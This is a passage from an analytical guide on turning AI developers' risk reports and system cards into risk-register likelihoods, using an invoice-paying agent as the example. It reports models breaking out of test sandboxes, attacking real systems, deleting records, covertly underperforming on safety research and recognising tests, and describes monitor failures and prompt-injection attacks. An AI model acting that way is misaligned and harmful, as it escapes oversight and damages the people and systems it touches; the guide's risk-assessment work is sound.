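Anthropic's risk reports come closest to what a risk register needs, because Anthropic tries to assess overall risk in them instead of listing test results. The reports also use the same terms as a risk register, which makes their ratings easy to misapply.

The series started with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The first regular edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), followed in February. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, thought the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's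 voluntary safety policy, has rules for the scope, timing, contents, redactions and outside review of these reports.

The August edition runs to 186 pages and came out on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. Its argument about misalignment covers two models. One is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to a small number of trusted partners. The other, "Model 2", is an internal model that is slightly more capable overall. Anthropic doesn't plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Ordinary customers can't buy either model under those names, though Claude Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Claude Opus 5 came out after the coverage date, so a company that runs its invoice agent on Opus 5 would have to look in that model's system card.

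Anthropic considers three broad threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It rates novel weapons separately from known ones, which makes four ratings. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, two of the four got worse, though neither rose above "low". Automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic is less confident in that rating than before because its models now score at or near the top of its best tests.

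The misalignment threat involves a model that has powerful access inside an organisation. Acting on its own, the model exploits, manipulates or tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that raises the risk of significant harm later. Anthropic's example is a model that alters the results of AI safety research. The invoice agent has powerful access and could tamper with payee records, but it doesn't meet the definition because a $3 million theft, though serious for the company, would not make a later catastrophe more likely.

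Anthropic lists eight pathways by which the harm could come about:

1. The model holds back effort across a wide range of safety research.
2. It undermines particular safety projects.
3. It hides flaws in code that would help a future misaligned model.
4. It poisons the data that Anthropic will use to train future models.
5. It copies itself to outside computers and runs there without supervision.
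6. It keeps an unauthorised copy running undetected inside Anthropic.
7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions within major governments.

The first six on the list start inside Anthropic, the last two concern other AI developers and governments, and none concerns a wholesaler's accounts department.

### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

The quantity Anthropic is trying to assess is the catastrophic harm it should expect from misaligned behaviour by the covered models, after allowing for whatever people manage to stop. Call it H. In simplified notation, it has three parts:

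H = N + O + D

N is harm from misalignment that nobody intended and that acts through one of the eight pathways. O is harm from unintended misalignment that acts through any other pathway. D is harm from misalignment that a person or another model deliberately introduced.

Anthropic then divides N by the kind of misalignment:

N = K + P + C

K comes from misalignment that people have already observed. P comes from severe, undetected misalignment that affects the model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs, and C from severe, undetected misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. Each is the product of the chance that the misalignment exists (*p*), the expected harm if it does (*h*), and the chance that nobody stops the harm in time (*u*), so K = *p* × *h* × *u*.

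Anthropic gives most of the factors a rating in words and supports them with numbered claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Chance that nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (K) | High: already observed | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, widespread (P) | Very low (claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, in particular circumstances (C) | Low, together with harm (claim 4) | Low, together with chance (claim 4) | Low (claim 5) |

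The top left cell matters most to a customer. Anthropic accepts that its models are misaligned in ways it has seen, but the overall risk can still be low because it counts only catastrophic harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that known misalignment is certain (*p* = 1), that it would lead to a catastrophe once in 100,000 years, and that safeguards would stop nine in ten of those catastrophes. K would then be one catastrophe in a million years. Small misbehaviour, even every day, would not change that number, and an agent that misdirected $80,000 would add nothing to H.

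Claim 1, which supports most of the others, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If a model can't hide serious misbehaviour, Anthropic can treat not having seen any as evidence that there is little to see. If claim 1 is wrong, claims 3 and 4 lose much of their support at the same time, so the argument has the same problem of common-cause failure as the register.

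For claim 2, Anthropic argues that the misalignment it has seen consists of models trying too hard to complete a task, with no sign of a hidden aim. It cautions that deliberate underperformance is inherently hard to detect, and that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In that incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet.

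Anthropic gives four reasons for claim 3, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely. Earlier models trained in similar ways didn't show it. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the resulting behaviour was easy to spot. Misalignment that never appeared in training is unlikely to appear for the first time in use. And Anthropic believes that its pre-release assessment works even when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic has been less sure of the second reason since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The reasons for claim 4 are similar but weaker, because misbehaviour that occurs only in special circumstances is easier to miss. For claim 4, Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, which it thinks current models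 can't do.

Claim 5 concerns the chance of stopping the harm. For reversible harms, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, that monitoring would probably catch at least one, and that people would then fix the problem. Repeated attempts do make detection more likely. If monitoring independently catches one attempt in five, the chance that it catches at least one of ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. For irreversible harms, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, Anthropic argues separately that it could probably intervene in time.

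In Claim 5.4, Anthropic argues that outside customers' use is probably smaller in volume and more conservative than its own, so the risk is lower. That is reasonable for the eight pathways, since few customers let a model rewrite AI safety research. But the claim is about customers as a group. A company that lets an agent change bank details and draw on $3 million without a cap is not using it conservatively, and other customers' caution does not protect that company.

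Anthropic acknowledges that claim 6 is weaker than claim 5. It is only somewhat confident that it could prevent the harm if a model had widespread misalignment that nobody knew about, and it relies mainly on claim 3 to make that situation unlikely. Claims 7 and 8 cover the remaining parts of H. Claim 7 (for O) is that the eight pathways are sufficient, mainly on the grounds that Anthropic thought hard about the possibilities. Claim 8 (for D) is that secretly building in misalignment would be difficult and that few people would have a motive. These two claims are the weakest parts of the case, because no test can show that a list of dangers is complete.

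### Why the rating rose

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains the rise from "very low" to "low" by citing "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes four incidents. On 30 July the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after a mistake in a third party's test setup let them reach the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a fourth, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In all four cases the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards because the testers wanted to measure what they could do.

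Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because it had learned something about the models that made it less sure. The models themselves hadn't changed, so an invoice agent running on Claude would have handled its 200 invoices the same way the day before the announcement and the day after. The risk owner has good reason to reread the entries after the rise, but multiplying every likelihood by some factor would be a mistake. Anthropic attaches no number to either rating, so nobody outside the company can work out whether "low" means twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times.

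### What belongs in the register

The August rating shouldn't go into the likelihood field of any of the eight entries, because two of the three factors behind it don't apply to a customer. The harm factor leaves out every loss the accounts department could suffer. The factor for stopping harm depends on Anthropic's monitoring and on a model making several attempts, but one successful attempt is enough to send a payment to a criminal. If the company's own checks caught one bad payment in five, the first would have an 80% chance of getting through, and catching a later one would not recover the money already sent.

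Anthropic rates the remaining risk, that a model misbehaves in known ways, as high, but doesn't say how often this happens or in which tasks. System cards give more detail. They report results for each behaviour separately, and these results match the entries in a risk register much better than the overall rating does.

| Entry | Where to look |
|---|---|
| 15 and 19: hidden text redirects a payment or leaks messages | Prompt-injection tests in the system card |
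| 16: unmatched invoices marked as matched | Results on honest reporting and on cheating at tasks |
| 17: one layout misread every time | Document-reading scores, then a trial on the company's own invoices |
| 18: invoice paid twice | The payment tool's logs; the supplier hasn't tested this tool |
| 20: employee has his own account number entered | Tests of harmful requests made to models with tools |
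| 21: payee blocked without asking | Tests of models that exceed their authority |
| 22: manager's password used to get round a refusal | Results on evading restrictions, plus the cybersecurity rating |

The risk report is still useful to a company that buys from one supplier for many purposes. Such a company may want an entry for the supplier itself, covering the chance that it withdraws a model or discovers a serious fault in one. The entry should include the August rating, its date and the reasons for it, note that the event rated is a catastrophe, and name the covered models. It should also record any limits on what the supplier's statements cover, which the word "low" alone would leave out. In April, for example, Anthropic amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview three days after publishing it, to clarify that parts of it concerned only failures similar to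 those it had identified in that model, and not all future alignment risks.

### How OpenAI's and Google's ratings differ

OpenAI and Google put their main ratings in documents that each cover one model. Google publishes a model card and, for its most capable models, a separate report under the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. The table uses the report on Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, to show the format.

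| | Anthropic: August 2026 risk report | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra system card | Google: Gemini 3 Pro safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rated | Catastrophic harm from misaligned models | A model able to contribute to severe harm in one of three areas | A model reaching a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a severe risk without safeguards |
| Scale | Phrases such as "very low" and "low" | Below High, High, Critical | Reached or not reached, with an earlier alert level |
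| Method | A chain of claims, supported by tests and monitoring | Capability tests and judgement | Capability tests and judgement |
| Date | 14 August 2026, covering models to 15 July | Autumn 2026 | November 2025 |
| Outside review | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand one; it had not done so | OpenAI decides the rating | Google decides the rating, with some outside testing |

The ratings "low" and "Critical" apply to different stages, so comparing them doesn't show that Anthropic's models are safer. OpenAI and Google rate what a model could do before safeguards, which is closer to the severity behind an inherent risk. Anthropic's "low" describes the risk after safeguards, which is closer to a residual risk. The same model could have both ratings, just as a warehouse full of fireworks can contain a serious hazard but have a low fire risk if its sprinklers are good.

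The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The Next Web treats the trust's failure to use its power as the first open question about the August report. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 also cites outside testing, by METR, as consistent with the company's own view of the model's effect on AI research. That testing is outside evidence on one of the ratings, but it isn't an outside review of the alignment rating.

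### What the law requires suppliers to publish

Suppliers choose much of what they disclose, but three sets of rules now set a minimum. California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. The report summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and states how far outside evaluators took part. Both documents appear on the developer's website, although the developer may redact trade secrets and security details. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Customers see only an anonymised annual summary of these incident reports.

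SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, through certain causes such as a weapon or a cyberattack. The invoice agent's whole $3 million balance is 0.3% of the damage threshold. A supplier could therefore comply fully with the law without telling its customers anything about misdirected payments.

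New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and was amended to be close to California's law. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so customers will mostly see the same documents as under California's law. Developers must report incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish annual reports.

Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and give technical information to companies that build the model into their own systems, including what the model is for and how to integrate it. If the invoicing company operated in the EU and had built the agent itself, it would have a good case for asking for that information. If it had bought the agent ready-made, the information would go to the product vendor. Suppliers of the most powerful models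 must also assess systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, they send a full safety report on each such model to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish at most a summary, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce those risks.

None of these laws requires a 186-page document. The system card for Mythos 5 refers to two policies: the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with California's law. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of periodic risk reports at first, but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have withheld. A supplier can stop providing that kind of detail, so a customer who relies on it can ask for a commitment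 to continue when the contract comes up for renewal.

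## How far the statements can be relied on

Nearly everything in these documents comes from the company that sells the model, and customers can rarely check it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and these reviews are the nearest thing to an audit. They mostly critique the case Anthropic presents, which is narrower than assessing the risk from scratch.

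### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's trial report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read the unredacted text and an internal critique of it, interviewed key employees, and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. A draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic answered questions and revised its report, the final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones.

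METR's main doubt was about the written reasoning these models produce before they act. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR pointed out that a model may not need written reasoning to pursue a simple misaligned aim. For example, an agent can pay the wrong invoice without writing an explanation, which leaves no sign of the problem in its reasoning for a reviewer to find.

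METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) concerns Claude Opus 4.6. For the review, Anthropic shared five passages withheld from the public and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed with the overall rating, "very low but not negligible", but found significant problems in the reasoning behind three of Anthropic's four main claims. It was also "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 was unable to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees to show the limits of what the model could do unaided, and METR doubted that such a survey would catch a worrying new ability.

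Anthropic also told METR privately that one experiment, which tested how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, was flawed and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August 2026 argument with much less information, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes but kept all their conclusions. Readers still can't know whether a harsher review would have been published on the same terms. The blogger thezvi, in a heading in *Anthropic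 Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

METR's agreement with Anthropic covers only catastrophic risk, so its doubts are more useful to the accounts department. If Anthropic's tests may miss a model that hides what it is doing, they may also miss an agent that marks unmatched invoices as matched (entry 16).

### What evaluators can see now

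METR had far better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report. It also provided internal data over about eleven weeks and let METR interview employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted text. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

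Anthropic was less certain in private than in public about how much AI had sped up its research. Its public report claimed a significant gain, though less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public claim may well have been true, but it left out this uncertainty. Customers' bills don't depend on the figure, but customers may wonder how much doubt a supplier removes from the statements that do matter to them.

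METR had better access, but outsiders still can't easily check its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR acknowledges that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

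In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and proposed that every leading developer do the same. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had already taken part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR tested their internal models and could read the models' reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

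*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the companies, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it access and free use of their models.

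Gyges is right about authority, but METR's record on judgement is better than the criticism suggests. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. In November, METR questioned whether Anthropic was still below its own threshold. A reviewer too close to Anthropic to object would probably have softened both points.

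### Errors that Anthropic disclosed

A reviewer who checks a supplier's argument will usually miss a gap that the supplier doesn't know about. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological-weapons content did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging, so nobody could find the problem without going back to the raw conversations.

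Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That finding is fairly reassuring about this incident, although it depends on an Anthropic model having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic also concluded that it is now more likely to have similar problems it doesn't know about.

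The discovery led Anthropic to revise the risk rating it had published in February without considering these platforms. It now rates the risk its models posed at that time as "low" rather than "very low".

Anthropic changed ratings between "low" and "very low" two other times in 2026, for different reasons. The June correction to the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fixed a summary that didn't match the body of the document. The August rise in the misalignment rating reflected uncertainty, and Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Only the February revision meant a safeguard had failed. A customer who records the rating without the reason can't tell a failed safeguard from a drafting mistake.

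Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and had it review the draft of the August report. Its review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for redacting an informative incident in full. A review by a supplier's own model is hardly independent, but Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them, so customers can give them some weight.

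### Models under test that entered real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, in the incident that reached Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted the search that Anthropic describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, as Willison (2026), a software developer, noted on his blog. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but because of the setup mistake they did. Anthropic later found a fourth case of its own, and the table also includes the case that the UK AI Security Institute reported.

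| Model | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Broke into the systems of Hugging Face | OpenAI's disclosure, July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed | Anthropic's first search |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Anthropic's first search |
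| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real | Anthropic's first search |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026 | Anthropic, in August, while gathering transcripts for METR |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Took unauthorised actions on the live internet | The UK AI Security Institute's report, August 2026 |

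Anthropic's first search missed the January case because it skipped a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many, and found nothing else as severe. The late discovery also weakens a point in METR's March review of Opus 4.6, where METR took some reassurance from weeks of public use without major incidents. Nobody knew then that an early version of the model had already broken into real systems during a test. This doesn't contradict METR's statement, which was about public use, but a lack of known incidents is weak evidence unless somebody has searched for them.

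Anthropic also had to withdraw its first explanation. In July it described the three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose list of complaints thezvi reproduces, notes that Anthropic made a similar argument in a letter to Congress and later withdrew it. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

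By September Anthropic had rerun the models from different points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task, and that Anthropic should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. The Institute's case is even harder to blame on a faulty setup, because its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

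These cases also exposed weaknesses in the checks that suppliers cite as reassurance. Anthropic admits that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards, but these would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Filters that block actions did better, and those on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three cases that Anthropic studied in depth.

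Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. Paying invoices is ordinary use in that sense, but an agent's reasoning could still be biased. An agent that has to clear a queue could treat a near match as a match, and a monitor that reads only the agent's explanation might accept it.

### When a model recognises a test

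Evaluation awareness is a model's detection that it is in a test. It distorts the results if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a tester sends the invoice agent 1,000 invoices containing hidden instructions. Let *q* be the share that the model recognises as tests, *a* its failure rate on those, and *b* its failure rate on the rest. The tester measures

measured rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

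If a model recognises 800 of 1,000 invoices as tests and never fails on them, but fails on 5% of the other 200, the tester counts 10 failures and reports a failure rate of 1%. In real use, if the model takes every invoice for a real one, the rate is 5%. A test with 100,000 invoices would still give a rate of about 1% if the model recognised the same share of them, though with less random error.

Test recognition distorts results most for badly behaved models, which may pass only because they recognise the test, while well-behaved models would pass either way. thezvi makes a similar argument about the August report, that test recognition undermines an assessment much more if the model is dangerous. METR's main disagreement in March was that Anthropic had relied on artificial tests without analysing in depth how recognition affected behaviour. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August argument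 that recognition may be more common than it believes.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, as OpenAI found with its own tests. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so their rate on a real system might be much lower. But Mythos 5 had also described its surroundings as a simulation when it was on the real internet, so a model's good behaviour in situations it considers real is a protection only if it can tell when a situation is real.

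A model may also work differently depending on what a task appears to be for. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks under two descriptions. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that the model completed about 16% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was described as capabilities work, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the underperformance. Marcus Williams, a researcher, said there was no evidence that it was strategic. Whatever the motive, a good average score across many tasks could hide a similar drop on the one task a customer cares about.

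### What suppliers gain from what they publish

A supplier launching a model gains from reassuring customers, and a company selling shares gains from listing every danger. In autumn 2026 Anthropic had reasons to do both. The statements that deserve the most weight are those that go against the company's interest in publishing the document. Anthropic's admission about the missing filters is an example, since it was embarrassing and few outsiders could have discovered the problem. A "low" in a risk report and a "may" in a prospectus are weaker evidence, because the company had reasons to write them whatever the actual risk.

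A supplier's safeguards can fail even when its intentions are good. Amodei defended Anthropic's record by listing choices that had cost it money, such as withholding its Mythos-class models from general release from February to June while it prepared stronger cybersecurity safeguards. Such choices are better evidence of intent than promises are, but the biological filters still failed to run for eleven months. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with major launches, resigned in October. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and put particular blame on their culture.

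Some people object that marking down a candid supplier discourages others from being candid. To test this objection, suppose that half of all suppliers have a certain fault, and that a thorough search finds it four times in five.

| Supplier | What it publishes | Chance that it had the fault |
|---|---|---|
| A | It searched and found the fault | 100% |
| B | It searched and found nothing | About 17% |
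| C | Nothing | 50% |

A customer that counted only disclosed faults would rank B and C equally, although C is three times as likely to have the fault. That would indeed reward C for its silence, but the objection doesn't excuse A, which certainly had the fault, even if A can now fix it. The customer should raise its estimate for A until there is evidence of a fix, and should leave its estimate for C at 50% rather than lower it because C disclosed nothing.

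Disclosures by one supplier have so far prompted little disclosure by others. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found cases from earlier in the year. Anthropic hoped that publishing its filter failure would prompt other developers to check for the same gap, but in August The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Customers can help by asking every supplier what it searched, when, and what it found.

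### A scale of evidence

A company can rank the evidence behind a register entry by how much of it the supplier controlled and whether anyone else can check it. The strongest kind comes first.

| Level | Kind of evidence | Example | What the supplier controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outside body runs its own test and reports what happened | The UK AI Security Institute's report on Claude Mythos 5 | Access to the model |
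| 2 | An outside reviewer examines internal data | METR's November 2026 review of automated research | Access to the data, and redactions |
| 3 | The supplier publishes raw material that others can recheck | Anthropic's transcript of the Mythos 5 incident | The choice of what to publish |
| 4 | An outside reviewer examines only the supplier's own account | The October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues | All the evidence, and a veto |
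| 5 | The supplier publishes a result without the underlying data | Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts | The search, the data and the wording |
| 6 | The supplier states a belief without a measurement | Anthropic's view that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use | Everything |

An admission against the supplier's own interest can move up a level or two, since the supplier had little reason to invent it. The scale does not measure relevance. The Institute's report is at the top, but it concerns a model on the open internet without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so it is almost no help with entry 17, on the misread invoice layout. A test that the company runs on its own invoices is also level 1 evidence, and it measures the risk described in that entry.

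## From a supplier's statement to a likelihood in the register

A likelihood in the register is the chance that an event happens to one company in one year. Suppliers publish a different figure, usually the share of test attempts in which a model did something wrong. Converting the supplier's figure into a likelihood takes six steps.

1. Identify the exact model version the agent runs on and its configuration, including which safeguards are on.
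2. Copy the supplier's claim word for word, with the event it counts, the test conditions and the date.
3. Match the claim to one entry in the register. If it fits none of them, leave it out.
4. Adjust for the company's own volume and exposure, meaning how often the agent meets the situation in the test.
5. Widen the range to allow for differences between the test and the company's use.
6. Record the source and its grade on the six-level scale of evidence.

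Suppose the invoice agent runs on Claude Opus 5, and the company wants a likelihood for entry 15, in which hidden text in an invoice makes the agent replace a payee's bank details.

### Finding the claim that fits

A product's name doesn't always identify the model. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ChatGPT users but left the July version running in Codex, its coding agent, and in ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Two departments that both told the risk manager they used GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore have been using different models.

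One model can also have two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these two, like the earlier pair, differ only in their safeguards. When Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model (Opus 4.8 or Opus 5) answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A failure rate for Fable 5.2 doesn't apply to those answers, which also occur in office work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that a benchmark of professional tasks counted only 113 of Fable 5.2's 122 results because the other nine used a fallback model.

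How a company connects to the model also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes apps that switch to the fallback model automatically and tell the user. The API, through which other companies' software calls the model, doesn't switch by default. Anthropic also changed one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of publishing the card, so the record should include the date of the configuration.

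Copying the claim exactly also helps prevent people from reading a score the wrong way round. VentureBeat, a technology news site, points out that Anthropic reports how often attacks succeed, so low numbers are good, while OpenAI reports a robustness score, where high numbers are good. A robustness score of 97% means that 3% of the attacks succeeded.

Two identical figures can also describe different events. Anthropic reports that a single prompt injection succeeds against Opus 5 in 0.2% of attempts. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an average attack success rate of 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. But those attackers were trying to extract the model's hidden reasoning, which a rival could use to train another model, so OpenAI's figure does not help with any of the eight entries.

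### Turning a rate into a yearly chance

Let *p* be the chance that one hostile invoice succeeds and *n* the number that arrive in a year. Each invoice fails with a chance of 1 − *p*. If the invoices are independent, all of them fail with a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With invented inputs of *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 40, the likelihood is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18% a year. If criminals get ten tries with each invoice, perhaps by rewording the hidden text and sending it again, there are 400 tries and the likelihood rises to about 87%. Only hostile invoices count towards *n*. Multiplying 0.5% by all 50,000 invoices would wrongly predict 250 frauds a year, because nearly all of those invoices come from honest payees.

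The value of *p* should reflect the company's own checks. If phoning payees caught half of the false account numbers, *p* would fall to 0.25% and the yearly chance to just under 10%.

A test without any failures needs a different formula, because putting *p* = 0 into the first one would imply that the event is impossible. Statisticians usually take the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result, which means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *n* is now the number of test runs. The answer is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, so people call it the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be 0.3%. If the test checked for misread amounts on ordinary invoices, that rate would mean 150 misread invoices among the year's 50,000. Lowering the limit to five would take 30,000 clean runs, or about seven months of invoices.

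Both formulas assume that every try has the same chance of success and that no result affects another. Real attacks break these assumptions. For example, if one criminal sends 40 invoices with the same hidden text, they will probably all fail or all work. The chance of at least one success is then nearer 0.5% than 18%, but the loss may be 40 times as large as from a single success. The expected number of successes is 0.2 a year in both cases. The rule of three has the same weakness, since 1,000 test invoices in a single layout are closer to one test than to 1,000.

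Targets also differ in how easy they are to attack. Suppose half of all attack methods never work and the other half work 1% of the time. The average is still 0.5%, but a criminal who picks one method and tries it 400 times has about a 49% chance of success, rather than the 87% the formula predicts. Published results show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. A supplier's published figure for repeated attempts is therefore better than one calculated from a single attempt.

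Criminals who learn from their failures raise the chance again. A fraudster can see whether the money arrived and change the wording if it didn't, so later attempts may be more dangerous.

### Published rates for prompt injection

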